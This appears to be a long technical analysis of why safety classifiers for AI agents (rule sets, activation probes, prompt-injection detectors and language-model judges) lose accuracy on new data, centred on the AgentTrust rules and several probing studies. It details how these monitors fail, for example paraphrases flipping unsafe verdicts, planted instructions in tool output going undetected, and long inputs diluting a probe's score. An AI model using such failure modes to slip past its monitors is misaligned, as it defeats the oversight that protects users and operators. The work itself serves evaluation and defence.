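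Such a small value is unlikely in practice. To cover both classifiers, the family must include both regular expressions and language models, and broadening a family can raise d but never lower it. Leong found that for three of four safety classifiers, a linear model could perfectly separate the old prompts from the new ones using the classifier's internal representation of the text. For a family of linear classifiers on that representation, the estimated d would be at its maximum of 2, and the bound would allow an error of 100%. Chen and Xia's newer bound replaces λ, which they call loose, with a comparison of the labels on neighbouring cases, but it too limits the error of only one classifier at a time.

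The order depends on the cases where exactly one of the two classifiers is right. For classifiers A and B:

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = P(A right, B wrong) − P(B right, A wrong)

If B is never right where A is wrong, no change in the frequency of the cases can put B ahead. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, construct an example in which the weaker model is right and the stronger one wrong on 18% of cases. A shift in distribution then raises the weaker model's accuracy from 60% to 64.6% and lowers the stronger model's from 70% to 57.3%. By their measure, that shift is no larger than the one between the ImageNet test set and its replication. Among the 66 ImageNet models they examined, the share of cases where only the weaker model was right was below 9% for every pair, which makes reversals harder.

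A rule set and a judge share fewer mistakes than two judges do. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports on 560 actions that should have been blocked. The rules missed about 75 and one judge missed about 59, but they had only 7 misses in common. Two judges that each missed about 59 had 29 in common. A distribution shift therefore has much more scope to reverse the ranking of a rule set and a judge than the ranking of two judges.

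### Reversal through a change in the mix

Yang divides dangerous actions into two types. A threat with a fixed signature contains some text that harmless actions almost never contain, such as "rm -rf /". A threat that depends on intent looks like ordinary work. For example, the same program can send usage statistics to the company's own server or passwords to a thief, and the destination and content determine whether the action is dangerous.

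Suppose rules and a judge have the following accuracy on each type of case, counting both threats and harmless lookalikes. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-signature cases | 98% | 90% |
| Intent-dependent cases | 45% | 85% |
| Overall, if 95% are fixed-signature | 95.4% | 89.8% |
| Overall, if 48% are fixed-signature | 70.4% | 87.4% |

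Each overall figure is a weighted average. For the rules in the third row, it is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 45 = 95.4. Between the last two rows, the rules go from almost 6 points ahead to 17 points behind, even though neither classifier's performance on any kind of example changed.

The crossing point is the share s of fixed-signature cases at which the two are level:

98s + 45(1 − s) = 90s + 85(1 − s)

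This simplifies to 8s = 40(1 − s), so s = 40/48, or 83.3%. The rules lead by 8 points on fixed-signature cases and trail by 40 on intent-dependent ones, so they need more than five fixed-signature cases for every intent-dependent one to stay ahead. A change in the mix can reverse the order if and only if each classifier is better on one of the two types.

Prior shift can reverse a ranking by accuracy in the same way. Suppose one classifier has 95% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and another has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On a test where 55% of the examples are dangerous, the first is more accurate, with 92.8% against 88.6%. In traffic where only 0.1% of the examples are dangerous, the second is more accurate, with 99.0% against 90.0%. The two are equally accurate when 37.5% of the examples are dangerous.

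Developers can predict this kind of reversal from the old test if they report a score for each category, because they can then compute the new averages from the expected mix in the new source. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) presents a method based on this idea. Users write simple functions that sort cases into groups, and the program reweights the old results to match how often those groups appear in unlabelled new data.

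The crossing point is only a rough estimate because the rare category has few cases. An old test of 600 cases with 95% fixed signatures has only 30 that depend on intent, and the margins of error on those 30 are about 18 percentage points for the rules and 13 for the judge.

### Reversal within a category

Accuracy can also change inside a category, because the new source phrases the same kind of threat differently. If category k has share αₖ in the old source and βₖ in the new one, and a classifier's accuracy on it goes from aₖ to a′ₖ, the change in overall accuracy is

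Σ (βₖ − αₖ) aₖ + Σ βₖ (a′ₖ − aₖ)

The first sum is the effect of the mix and the second is the effect of changes within categories. Cai and colleagues give a more general version of this split that works for any grouping of the cases.

Even if the mix in the example stays at 95% fixed-signature cases, the new source might delete files with commands that the rule author never saw. If this lowered the rules' accuracy on fixed-signature cases from 98% to 92% and nothing else changed, their overall accuracy would be 89.7%, just below the judge's 89.8%. The six-point drop would erase the rules' lead because almost all the cases are fixed-signature.

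No reweighting of the old category scores can reveal this. The rules scored 98% on fixed-signature cases in the old test, and the reweighted scores still rank them first whenever such cases make up more than 83.3% of the data. Finer categories help only if the old test contains some cases with the new phrasing. Reweighting multiplies the result on each old case by how much more common such cases are in the new source, so a kind of input missing from the old test has no result to multiply. Chen and colleagues also show that the estimate is biased whenever a relevant property shifts and the groups that users define don't capture it.

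How much rewording matters depends on what gets reworded. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six safety classifiers on paraphrases that kept the meaning of the text. Paraphrasing flipped between 36% and 75% of confident unsafe verdicts, depending on the classifier, but under 1% of confident safe ones. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found much smaller effects from English rewording, at most 1.4 points beyond the spacing change for any general-purpose model, but they reworded only the user's request, not the action. A corpus written by other people will normally phrase the actions differently too.

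A change in the mix of cases is unlikely to account for all of AgentTrust's fall from about 95% to 48%. About 48% of the cases in Yang's separate corpus are of the fixed-signature type. If the rules had still been right on 98% of those, those cases alone would have given them 47% overall, and a total of 48% would mean that they were right on only about 2% of the rest. Yang's scores by category rule out the 98% figure, since the rules also did poorly on threats with fixed signatures.

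## Why learned classifiers pass in-distribution tests for the wrong reasons

A rule set's author chooses its patterns, but a learned classifier can give weight to anything that predicts the labels in its development data. Features that predict the labels in one dataset but have nothing to do with danger, such as formatting, are called shortcuts. A classifier that relies on them can score almost perfectly on a held-out split and still fail on an independent corpus.

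### How a shortcut produces a high score

A training set might contain 1,000 office emails, all safe, and 1,000 role-play prompts, all attacks. Every email has a subject line and no role-play prompt does, so checking for a subject line separates the two groups without error. A feature that tracked real danger would misclassify some cases, because some attacks hide their purpose. Training reduces the total error on these 2,000 cases, so it gives the subject line a large weight.

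A random split then sets aside 400 of the cases for testing. They come from the same two sources, and the classifier gets all of them right. This test can't distinguish a classifier that recognises attacks from one that recognises emails, because both would give each case the same label. In use, the one that recognises emails would pass an email with planted instructions and flag a novelist's harmless role-play.

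Templates shared between training and test prompts can also inflate in-distribution accuracy. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split of prompts built from templates, where 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Accuracy was 75.5% on a test whose attacks came mostly from three types withheld from training. Those attacks were new in kind as well as in wording, so repeated templates may explain only part of the difference.

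Public datasets make such shortcuts easy to find. In Fomin's collection, six datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. One of the attack-only datasets, Mosscap, consists of attempts to make a model reveal a password. All of its roughly 10,000 prompts come with the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), so a classifier can label them correctly just by recognising that text.

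Based on the published dataset sizes, a classifier given only the name of each prompt's dataset would be about 90% accurate on the pooled collection, with an AUC of about 0.974, if it gave each prompt a score equal to the share of attacks in that dataset.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin compared two ways of testing linear probes on this collection. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles all the prompts into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Every part contains prompts from every dataset. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged one very small dataset into Mosscap, which left 17 rounds.

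On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with a whole dataset left out, a gap of 8.4 points. The gap was 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B. In cross-validation, the Llama probe ranked last of the four, 0.002 or 0.003 behind the others, but with a dataset left out it ranked second, far ahead of both Qwen probes.

Six datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison for each source. The figures are accuracies for the Llama probe.

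| Dataset | New prompts from a source used in training | Whole dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks, hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks, role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (ordinary office email) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (prompt injection) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
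| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The Deepset test has only 116 prompts, so its margin of error of about 7 points is larger than the gap.

With Enron left out, much of the email still in the training data came from LLMail and BIPIA, two collections in which nearly every item contains a planted instruction. The probe then flagged 17.4% of Enron's harmless emails, compared with 0.8% when it had trained on other Enron emails. It seems to have used email format as a shortcut, as a sign of safety when trained with Enron and as a sign of danger when trained without it, although Fomin did not test this explanation.

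Jayavibhav has the largest gap, and recognising the source alone can't explain it. Half of its prompts are attacks, so a classifier that recognised only the source would score about 50% on it. The probe's 94.5% must come from differences between attacks and harmless prompts within the dataset, many of which evidently don't hold elsewhere. Those differences could come from templates or from the dataset's own convention about what counts as an attack.

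One objection to the study is that eleven of its 17 datasets each contain only one class. The mixed datasets partly answer this objection, because the weighted gap on five of the six was 12.5 points, larger than the overall figure. Fomin excluded the sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of it is attacks.

A gap of this kind can reflect missing training examples as well as shortcuts. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, planted instructions and password extraction, so leaving one out of training can remove the main examples of a kind of attack. Even a probe that had learned only real signs of danger would then lose accuracy.

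Thresholds account for another part. Each round trains a separate probe, and different probes may score on different scales. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the left-out datasets. Pooling the scores can therefore lower the AUC even if each probe ranks the prompts in its own test dataset well. Within single datasets, the AUC ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA. A team could fix some of these failures by resetting the threshold using a few labelled cases from the new source. That would help less on BIPIA, because the probe often scored harmless texts above attacks.

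The test may be too lenient in other respects. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of plainly harmful requests, so removing only one still leaves similar prompts in the training data. When Fomin removed both, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin looked for shortcuts directly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Each number, called a feature, is meant to correspond to one recognisable concept. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero on a typical token.

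A classifier trained on these features identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. With raw activations instead, it was right 89.1% of the time. The information needed for a source shortcut is therefore easy to extract, but these results don't show that the safety classifier uses it.

The retention metric comes closer to that question. It measures how much of a feature's weight survives when one dataset is missing from training:

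rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. The minimum corresponds to the dataset whose removal weakens the feature most. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out. A full weight of 2.00, for example, would have fallen to 0.06, giving r = 0.06/2.00 = 0.03. A negative r means that the feature switched from indicating danger to indicating safety, or the reverse.

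Fomin labelled a feature a shortcut if r was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama were shortcuts (28%), as were 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts, so they would have passed a simpler check. Features like these look like real signs of danger until the right dataset is left out.

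However, a feature can have low retention because it detects a real attack that appears mostly in one dataset. Mosscap supplies nearly all of the password-extraction prompts, so a feature that detected attempts to extract a password would lose much of its weight without Mosscap. Mosscap accounted for six of the shortcuts, more than any other dataset, and the metric can't distinguish features that detect its system prompt from features that detect its attacks.

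Fomin's own experiment provides the strongest evidence against a simple shortcut explanation. Removing all 14 identified shortcut features changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features that carry the same information and compensate. That is plausible, since 14 features are a tiny part of 131,072, but the result would have been the same if these features had never mattered. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

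### Seven attempts to close the gap

If source information and danger information were separate, a developer could delete the first and keep the second. Several standard methods for helping classifiers generalise assume that they are separate. Fomin tried seven fixes and measured how much each changed the overall leave-one-dataset-out result. The last fix in this table was tested on Gemma and the other six on Llama.

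| Fix | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1 ÷ dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 ÷ √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance safe and malicious prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
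| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these comes near the 8-point gap. Fomin tuned the methods only moderately, and the first gave unstable results, so better settings may exist.

Deleting the 16 directions that identify the dataset is the most informative of the seven. Deleting 16 random directions instead changed the result by only 0.02 points on average, so the dataset directions must also carry information about danger. This overlap is expected if, for example, only one dataset contains attacks through tool replies, because "this is a tool reply with an instruction in it" then identifies both the dataset and the danger. Deleting the dataset directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent, a collection of instructions planted in the replies of an agent's tools.

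A later method did somewhat better. David and Fomin (*Prompted to Discriminate*, 2026) appended a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. When each dataset was held out in turn, the instruction raised average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on a Qwen model whose AUC was already close to the maximum.

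The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as the real ones by this measure, but not at a strict threshold. With 1% of harmless prompts flagged, the real labels raised the share of attacks caught on Llama by 19.6 points, while the meaningless ones lowered it by 8.4. David and Fomin present this as a better probe and don't claim to have eliminated the gap.

### Changing the text to find the cause

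A more direct test for shortcuts is to change how dangerous a prompt is while keeping its form, or the reverse. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this with probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

To find out how hard the usual test is, they first paired one harmless dataset with one malicious dataset and set aside 20% for testing. The probes were more than 98% accurate. They then trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often each word or run of two or three words occurs in a prompt. For each label, harmless or malicious, such a classifier multiplies together how typical each word or run is of prompts with that label, then picks the label with the larger product. Using single words and pairs, these classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, and most combinations exceeded 95%.

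This shows that word counts are enough to do well on the test, but the probes may rely on something else, since two classifiers can reach the same verdicts using different features. Wang and colleagues also compared the two methods only on in-distribution tests, so we can't tell from their results which would do better on data from a new source.

The probes did very badly on new sources. One set was trained on harmless instructions from Alpaca and attacks from ForbiddenQuestions. In that set, the probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 99.4% on the held-out split but caught 0.4% of the attacks in AdvBench. It also flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts in another dataset, Dolly, so at that threshold it was more likely to flag a harmless Dolly prompt than an AdvBench attack. Sentence form may be the reason, since AdvBench phrases its attacks as instructions, and instructions were the harmless class in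 training.

To test the role of form, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in attack prompts while keeping the grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These prompts are harmless, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them. After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts in a different style, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% on the two datasets for which the paper gives results.

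The meaning was harmless both times, so the difference must come from the wording. Some substitutions make odd sentences, and GPT-4o may have left traces of the original topic in a few, but neither problem is likely to explain such a large change. Single words also mattered, as the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

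Text classifiers that don't use activations show the same dependence on form. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen released prompt-injection detectors. One of them, PIGuard, gave its maximum danger score to a tool's reply that said only that a password had been updated. It also flagged 24.6% of harmless README files (the introductory pages of software projects). When Liu removed the formatting code and links, the figure fell to 5.6%.

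PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could also check what it had trained on. The training set included 53 of the 62 attack texts in InjecAgent, but as short prompts. When Liu inserted all 62 into the output of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those with an attack it had not. Only nine attacks were new, so the difference means little, but there is no sign that training on the attack text helped once the surrounding text changed. On BIPIA, where PIGuard had trained on complete emails and tables with planted instructions, it caught 95.1% of attacks it had never seen, at a 1% false-positive rate.

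### Long inputs and broader training data

An in-distribution test cannot show how a classifier handles long inputs if all the development data is short. Kramár and colleagues trained probes, mostly on short prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and then tested them on prompts that placed the request inside entire code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

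The standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens, which explains much of what happened. If each attack token scored +4 and every other token −1 (invented figures), a 200-token prompt that was half attack would average +1.5, and the probe would flag it. With the same 100 attack tokens among 900,000, the average would be almost exactly −1, the same as for a harmless prompt.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
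|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe with 20 single-token maxima | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

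An attention probe uses the activations to weight some tokens more than others, but this helped little on long prompts. Taking the highest score over short windows solved most of the problem without any long training data, because harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower the maximum.

A maximum has the opposite weakness, since every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless window independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt with 1,000 windows and about 59% for one with 900,000. The probe with 20 single-token maxima flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts but 82.1% of long ones.

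Adding long prompts to the training data also reduced the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed, from 87.9% to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. It helped less with other kinds of shift. Missed attacks spread over several turns of conversation fell from 35.9% to 29.3%, and missed attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories fell from 43.4% to 35.5%. Misses on known jailbreaks rose slightly, from 2.4% to 3.3%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable design and diverse training data. However, they compared results with and without only one kind of added training data, long prompts, and many of their results have wide error bars.

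The probing studies also suggest that training on a variety of datasets helps. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 16 datasets, caught 90.8% of AdvBench, which was left out of training. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model, each trained on one harmless and one malicious dataset, caught 15.2% or 41.7%. The probes differ in other ways, and Fomin's training data still included HarmBench, the dataset most similar to AdvBench. Extra datasets seem to help most when one of them resembles the test data.

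### Whether a language-model judge escapes the problem

A judge doesn't train on the developer's examples, so it can't learn the accidental link between emails and safety in the developer's corpus. Wang and colleagues found that the same models whose activations the probes had misclassified scored between 96.5% and 100% on AdvBench, HarmBench and two harmless datasets when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. The comparison is incomplete because the reported results don't cover the harder cases, such as the attack prompts with the harmful words replaced.

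The results in the table of long prompts also partly favour judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed no more long attacks than short ones, but the cheaper Flash-Lite missed more than half of the long ones. Having no training data to overfit was therefore not enough, because the model must also be able to handle long inputs.

A judge's weak point is its prompt. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B with four different judge prompts on planted instructions (indirect injections) and on harmless prompts.

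| Classifier | Indirect injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, plain instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Judge, instruction that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Judge, three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Linear probe, dataset left out | 68.2% | 3.4% |

The security analyst prompt flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, so it hardly separated attacks from ordinary messages among BIPIA emails, even though its overall results look best. At a similar false-positive rate, the probe caught 22 percentage points more of the attacks than the judge with three examples, even though the probe had never trained on that dataset. So a classifier that loses accuracy on a new source can still do better there than a judge. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably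 do better on all four prompts.

The prompt affects how well a model detects even plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B caught over 99% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench with Wang and colleagues' prompt, but 85.8% of those in Fomin's versions of the two datasets with Fomin's plain instruction.

Liu's results suggest why a judge's accuracy changes from one source to another. Liu prompted Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a tool's output was trying to make an assistant do something the user did not request. At a 1% false-positive rate, the models caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, but 8% and 15% on BIPIA. The prompt asked about actions, but many of BIPIA's attacks only change the answer the user receives, for example by reversing its text. The Qwen judge caught 61% to 69% of the attacks hidden in code and 1% of those that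 altered the answer. Liu did not try other prompts, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

A developer who had tested that prompt only on AgentDojo would have had no reason to change it. Choosing a prompt by its score on one corpus can therefore fit a judge to that corpus's definition of an attack, even without training the model on any examples.

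## The AgentTrust experiment: rules ahead on the developer's corpora, behind on a separate one

In May 2026, Yang compared AgentTrust's 170 rules with a language-model judge, DeepSeek-V3, which is a general chat model and was given a short safety prompt. On 300 cases that had guided the writing of the rules, the rules gave the right verdict 95.0% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 82.3%. On a second corpus of 630 cases, the rules scored 95.4% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.1%. Yang concluded that even a strong language model couldn't match rules that encode knowledge of the field. A month later, Yang tested the rules on a third corpus, of 189 cases, where they scored 48.1% and the best judge scored 85.2%.

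### Three corpora and six classifiers

Yang based the first 300 cases on incident reports, developers' checklists and public catalogues of attacks, with 50 cases in each of six categories such as file operations and credential exposure. Each case is meant to be hard to distinguish from a counterpart with a different label. For example, deleting a project's folder of downloaded packages is fine, but deleting the whole disk is not. Yang labelled every case using a written rubric that covers whether the action is reversible, how far it reaches beyond the project and whether it touches credentials.

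The 630 cases came in five batches after the rules were frozen. They cover programming languages and tools that the first corpus leaves out, but they come from the same project and use the same list of threats.

The 189 cases concern cloud accounts, build pipelines, databases, network traffic and similar matters. According to Yang's October follow-up, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a language model helped to construct them, and their first labels came from applying a rubric. A second person, who was not an author of the AgentTrust papers, then relabelled all 224 candidate cases without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 193 cases, or 86%. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by luck:

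κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated but kept their overall proportions. Yang reports a kappa of 0.82, but the published counts give slightly less. Each of the three labels (allow, warn and block) is about equally common in both sets, so pₑ is at least one third and kappa is at most 0.79. Either value means good agreement. Yang kept only the cases with matching labels, then dropped four more after checking for giveaways and leakage, which left 189.

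The June comparison adds four judges to the rules and DeepSeek. The figures are percentages of exactly correct verdicts.

| Classifier | 300 development cases | 630 later cases | 189 separate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 94.7 | 95.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.0 | 85.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.7 | 76.2 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.3 | 80.0 | 75.7 |
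| DeepSeek | 85.0 | 87.1 | 69.8 |

The rules outperformed every judge on the first two corpora but did worse than all of them on the third. Of the 189 cases, the rules got 91 right and Opus got 161 right, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

The judges' ranking also changes. DeepSeek leads GPT-5.5 by 11 points on the 630 cases but trails it by 14 on the 189. Much of this reversal comes from false alarms. The share of safe actions that GPT-5.5 flagged fell from 19.7% in the 630 cases to 6.9% in the 189, while DeepSeek's share rose from 1.6% to 31.0%. Opus and Sonnet rank first and second among the judges throughout, although only three correct answers separate Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 on the 189 cases.

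DeepSeek's last place among the judges may reflect one version of the model more than weak judges in general. Each case has a human-written description of the action, and judging by the error counts in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, DeepSeek saw those descriptions in the June comparison and the other judges did not. When Yang later repeated the DeepSeek test with the descriptions shown, a newer version of the model flagged 8.6% of the safe actions in the 189 cases, down from 31.0%.

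### How much of the rules' early lead came from "warn"

Exact agreement counts a "warn" on a case labelled "block", or an "allow" on a case labelled "warn", as a complete failure. The error rates leave out the cases labelled "warn", and on the two developer corpora they give a different result from exact agreement. In this table, the last column combines the safe and dangerous cases, and sending a dangerous action to a human reviewer counts as catching it.

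| Corpus | Classifier | Safe actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed | Right on both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Rules | 2.3% | 6.2% | 95.8% |
| 300 | Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 7.8% | 96.2% |
| 630 | Rules | 2.1% | 6.1% | 95.3% |
| 630 | Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 9.9% | 93.0% |
| 189 | Rules | 22.4% | 52.9% | 59.3% |
| 189 | Opus 4.8 | 1.7% | 4.6% | 96.6% |

Without the "warn" cases, the rules' five-point lead on the 300 cases disappears, and Opus is ahead by one case. On the 630 cases, the lead falls from 4.4 points to 2.3. Yang similarly attributes most of the gap to the "subjective" warn class.

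This is unsurprising, because Yang decided where to draw the line between "allow", "warn" and "block". The rules apply that line directly. For example, one returns "warn" for any use of administrator rights. The judge prompt that Yang printed in May lists the four possible verdicts but doesn't define them, so it gives a judge no standard for when a warning is due. The first two corpora therefore partly measured agreement with Yang's view of what deserves a warning.

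On the 189 cases, the gap is 37 points with or without the "warn" cases, so the reversal is real. But the rules were only about level with the best judge at telling safe cases from dangerous ones on the developer's corpora, while they were far behind it on the third.

The smallest figures in the table are uncertain because the 189 cases include only 58 safe actions and 87 dangerous ones. Sonnet and Haiku flagged none of the 58 safe actions, but by the rule of three, their true false-positive rates could still be about 5%. The rules flagged 13 of the 58 (22.4%), with a 95% interval from about 14% to 35%.

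### Were the 630 cases unseen?

Yang described the 630 cases differently in the two papers. In May, Yang acknowledged patching the rules for some of these cases and so did not claim a zero-shot result. In June, Yang called the same corpus "held back from tuning" and said that nobody had seen it while writing the rules, but also said that the score comes from the patched rules. The two descriptions can't both be right, because a rule written in response to a case is tuned on that case.

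A score from before the patches would show how much they helped, but Section 6.6 of the May paper, which covers earlier versions, gives scores only for the 300 development cases. Those scores show how fast results can improve on cases the developer is working with. An early version with 22 rules scored 44.3%, the next version, with 68 rules and broader patterns, scored 94.0%, and a version with 86 rules scored 97.7%. Nearly doubling the number of rules, to 170, did not raise the score further.

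In October, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reported a rerun of the frozen, unpatched rules. The rerun showed that the patches had changed the verdict on only one of the 344 dangerous cases among the 630. The patched rules missed 21 of those 344, so the unpatched rules had missed 20 to 22. There is no matching figure for the 286 safe and "warn" cases.

Tuning on the test therefore seems to have distorted the results little here, at least on the dangerous cases. That makes the result more worrying, because the rules caught about 94% of dangerous actions they had not been patched to catch and still missed more than half of the dangerous actions in the next corpus. The fresh cases came from the same project and were built around the same list of threats, so they only showed how the rules would perform on more cases from that project.

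The 630 cases at least tested things that the 300 did not. AgentTrust has a component that undoes disguises in commands before the rules run. When Yang switched it off, accuracy on the 300 cases stayed at 95.0%, so a developer with only those cases could have deleted the component as useless. On the 630, which include about 95 disguised commands, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.3%, and the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.4% to 15.7%.

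### Yang's explanation and the extra rule pack

Yang attributes the collapse to intent-dependent threats. Each looks the same as a harmless case, so any rule that catches the threat also flags the harmless case. Yang calls this limit structural and argues that writing more rules will not remove it.

To test whether the rules fell behind simply because there were too few of them, Yang wrote an extra pack for cloud services, computing clusters and build pipelines, using separate development cases with similar threats, and then ran the enlarged rule set on the 189 cases. Yang published the results as percentages for each category. The counts below reproduce all of those percentages and all three totals.

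| Category, with Yang's label | Cases | Rules right | Rules and pack right | Opus 4.8 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and persistence (fixed signature) | 22 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| File configuration (mixed) | 24 | 12 | 14 | 19 |
| Cloud identities and secrets (mixed) | 20 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Network traffic (intent-dependent) | 23 | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| Build pipelines (intent-dependent) | 25 | 9 | 12 | 24 |
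| Software packages (intent-dependent) | 20 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Monitoring (intent-dependent) | 27 | 16 | 16 | 21 |
| Databases (intent-dependent) | 28 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| All | 189 | 91 | 106 | 161 |

The pack raised accuracy from 48% to 56% and cut the number of missed dangerous actions from 46 to 29, with no change in the false-positive rate. It brought no improvement on software packages, monitoring or databases, and Yang treats this as the main evidence for a structural limit.

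The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Yang describes the pack as covering cloud services, clusters and build pipelines, so it isn't clear how much effort went into rules for databases or software packages. The false-positive rate is also evidence against Yang's explanation. If the pack had contained rules that caught database attacks along with their harmless counterparts, false alarms should have increased, but they stayed at 13 of 58. Most likely the new rules rarely matched anything in those three categories, as would be expected if the pack didn't cover them.

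Two categories that Yang labels intent-dependent in the table did improve, network traffic from 12 to 15 and build pipelines from 9 to 12, but in the text Yang lists both among the categories with stable signatures. The labels change again in a later experiment, where Yang counts 98 cases as intent-dependent, or 52% of the corpus. By the table's labels, it would be 123 of 189, or 65%. Going by the categories with reported results, the 98 cases include cloud identities and secrets, where the pack helped most, and leave out software packages, where it didn't help at all. Yang labeled whole categories rather than single cases, so the experiment can't show how the rules did on intent-dependent actions specifically.

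Yang also cites a "cheat" rule set, supposedly tuned as closely as possible to the developer's own data, which scored 47.6% on the 189 cases. This result adds little because the set contains only the four rules for made-up domain names, and there was no reason to expect those names in another corpus.

### A different mix of threats can't explain the reversal

Opus, the judge, beats the rules in all eight categories, including shell commands, the rules' best category, where it leads 18 to 16. The rules therefore don't trail just because the 189 cases contain more of the threats they handle badly. No weighting of these eight categories would put the rules ahead, so the crossing-point calculation from the section on kinds of shift has no solution here.

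A two-case lead is within the margin of error, so the rules might be as good as Opus on shell commands. Even so, they scored 73% there, against about 95% on the developer's corpora. Those corpora use different categories, so the comparison is inexact. But shell commands are the only category that Yang labels as purely fixed-signature. If the rules did worse on the separate corpus only because it has a different mix of cases, they should have scored about as well on shell commands as they did on the developer's corpora.

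The 189 cases in the third corpus may be harder than those in the second, but not for every classifier. Opus lost 6 points between the two corpora, while GPT-5.5 gained 7.

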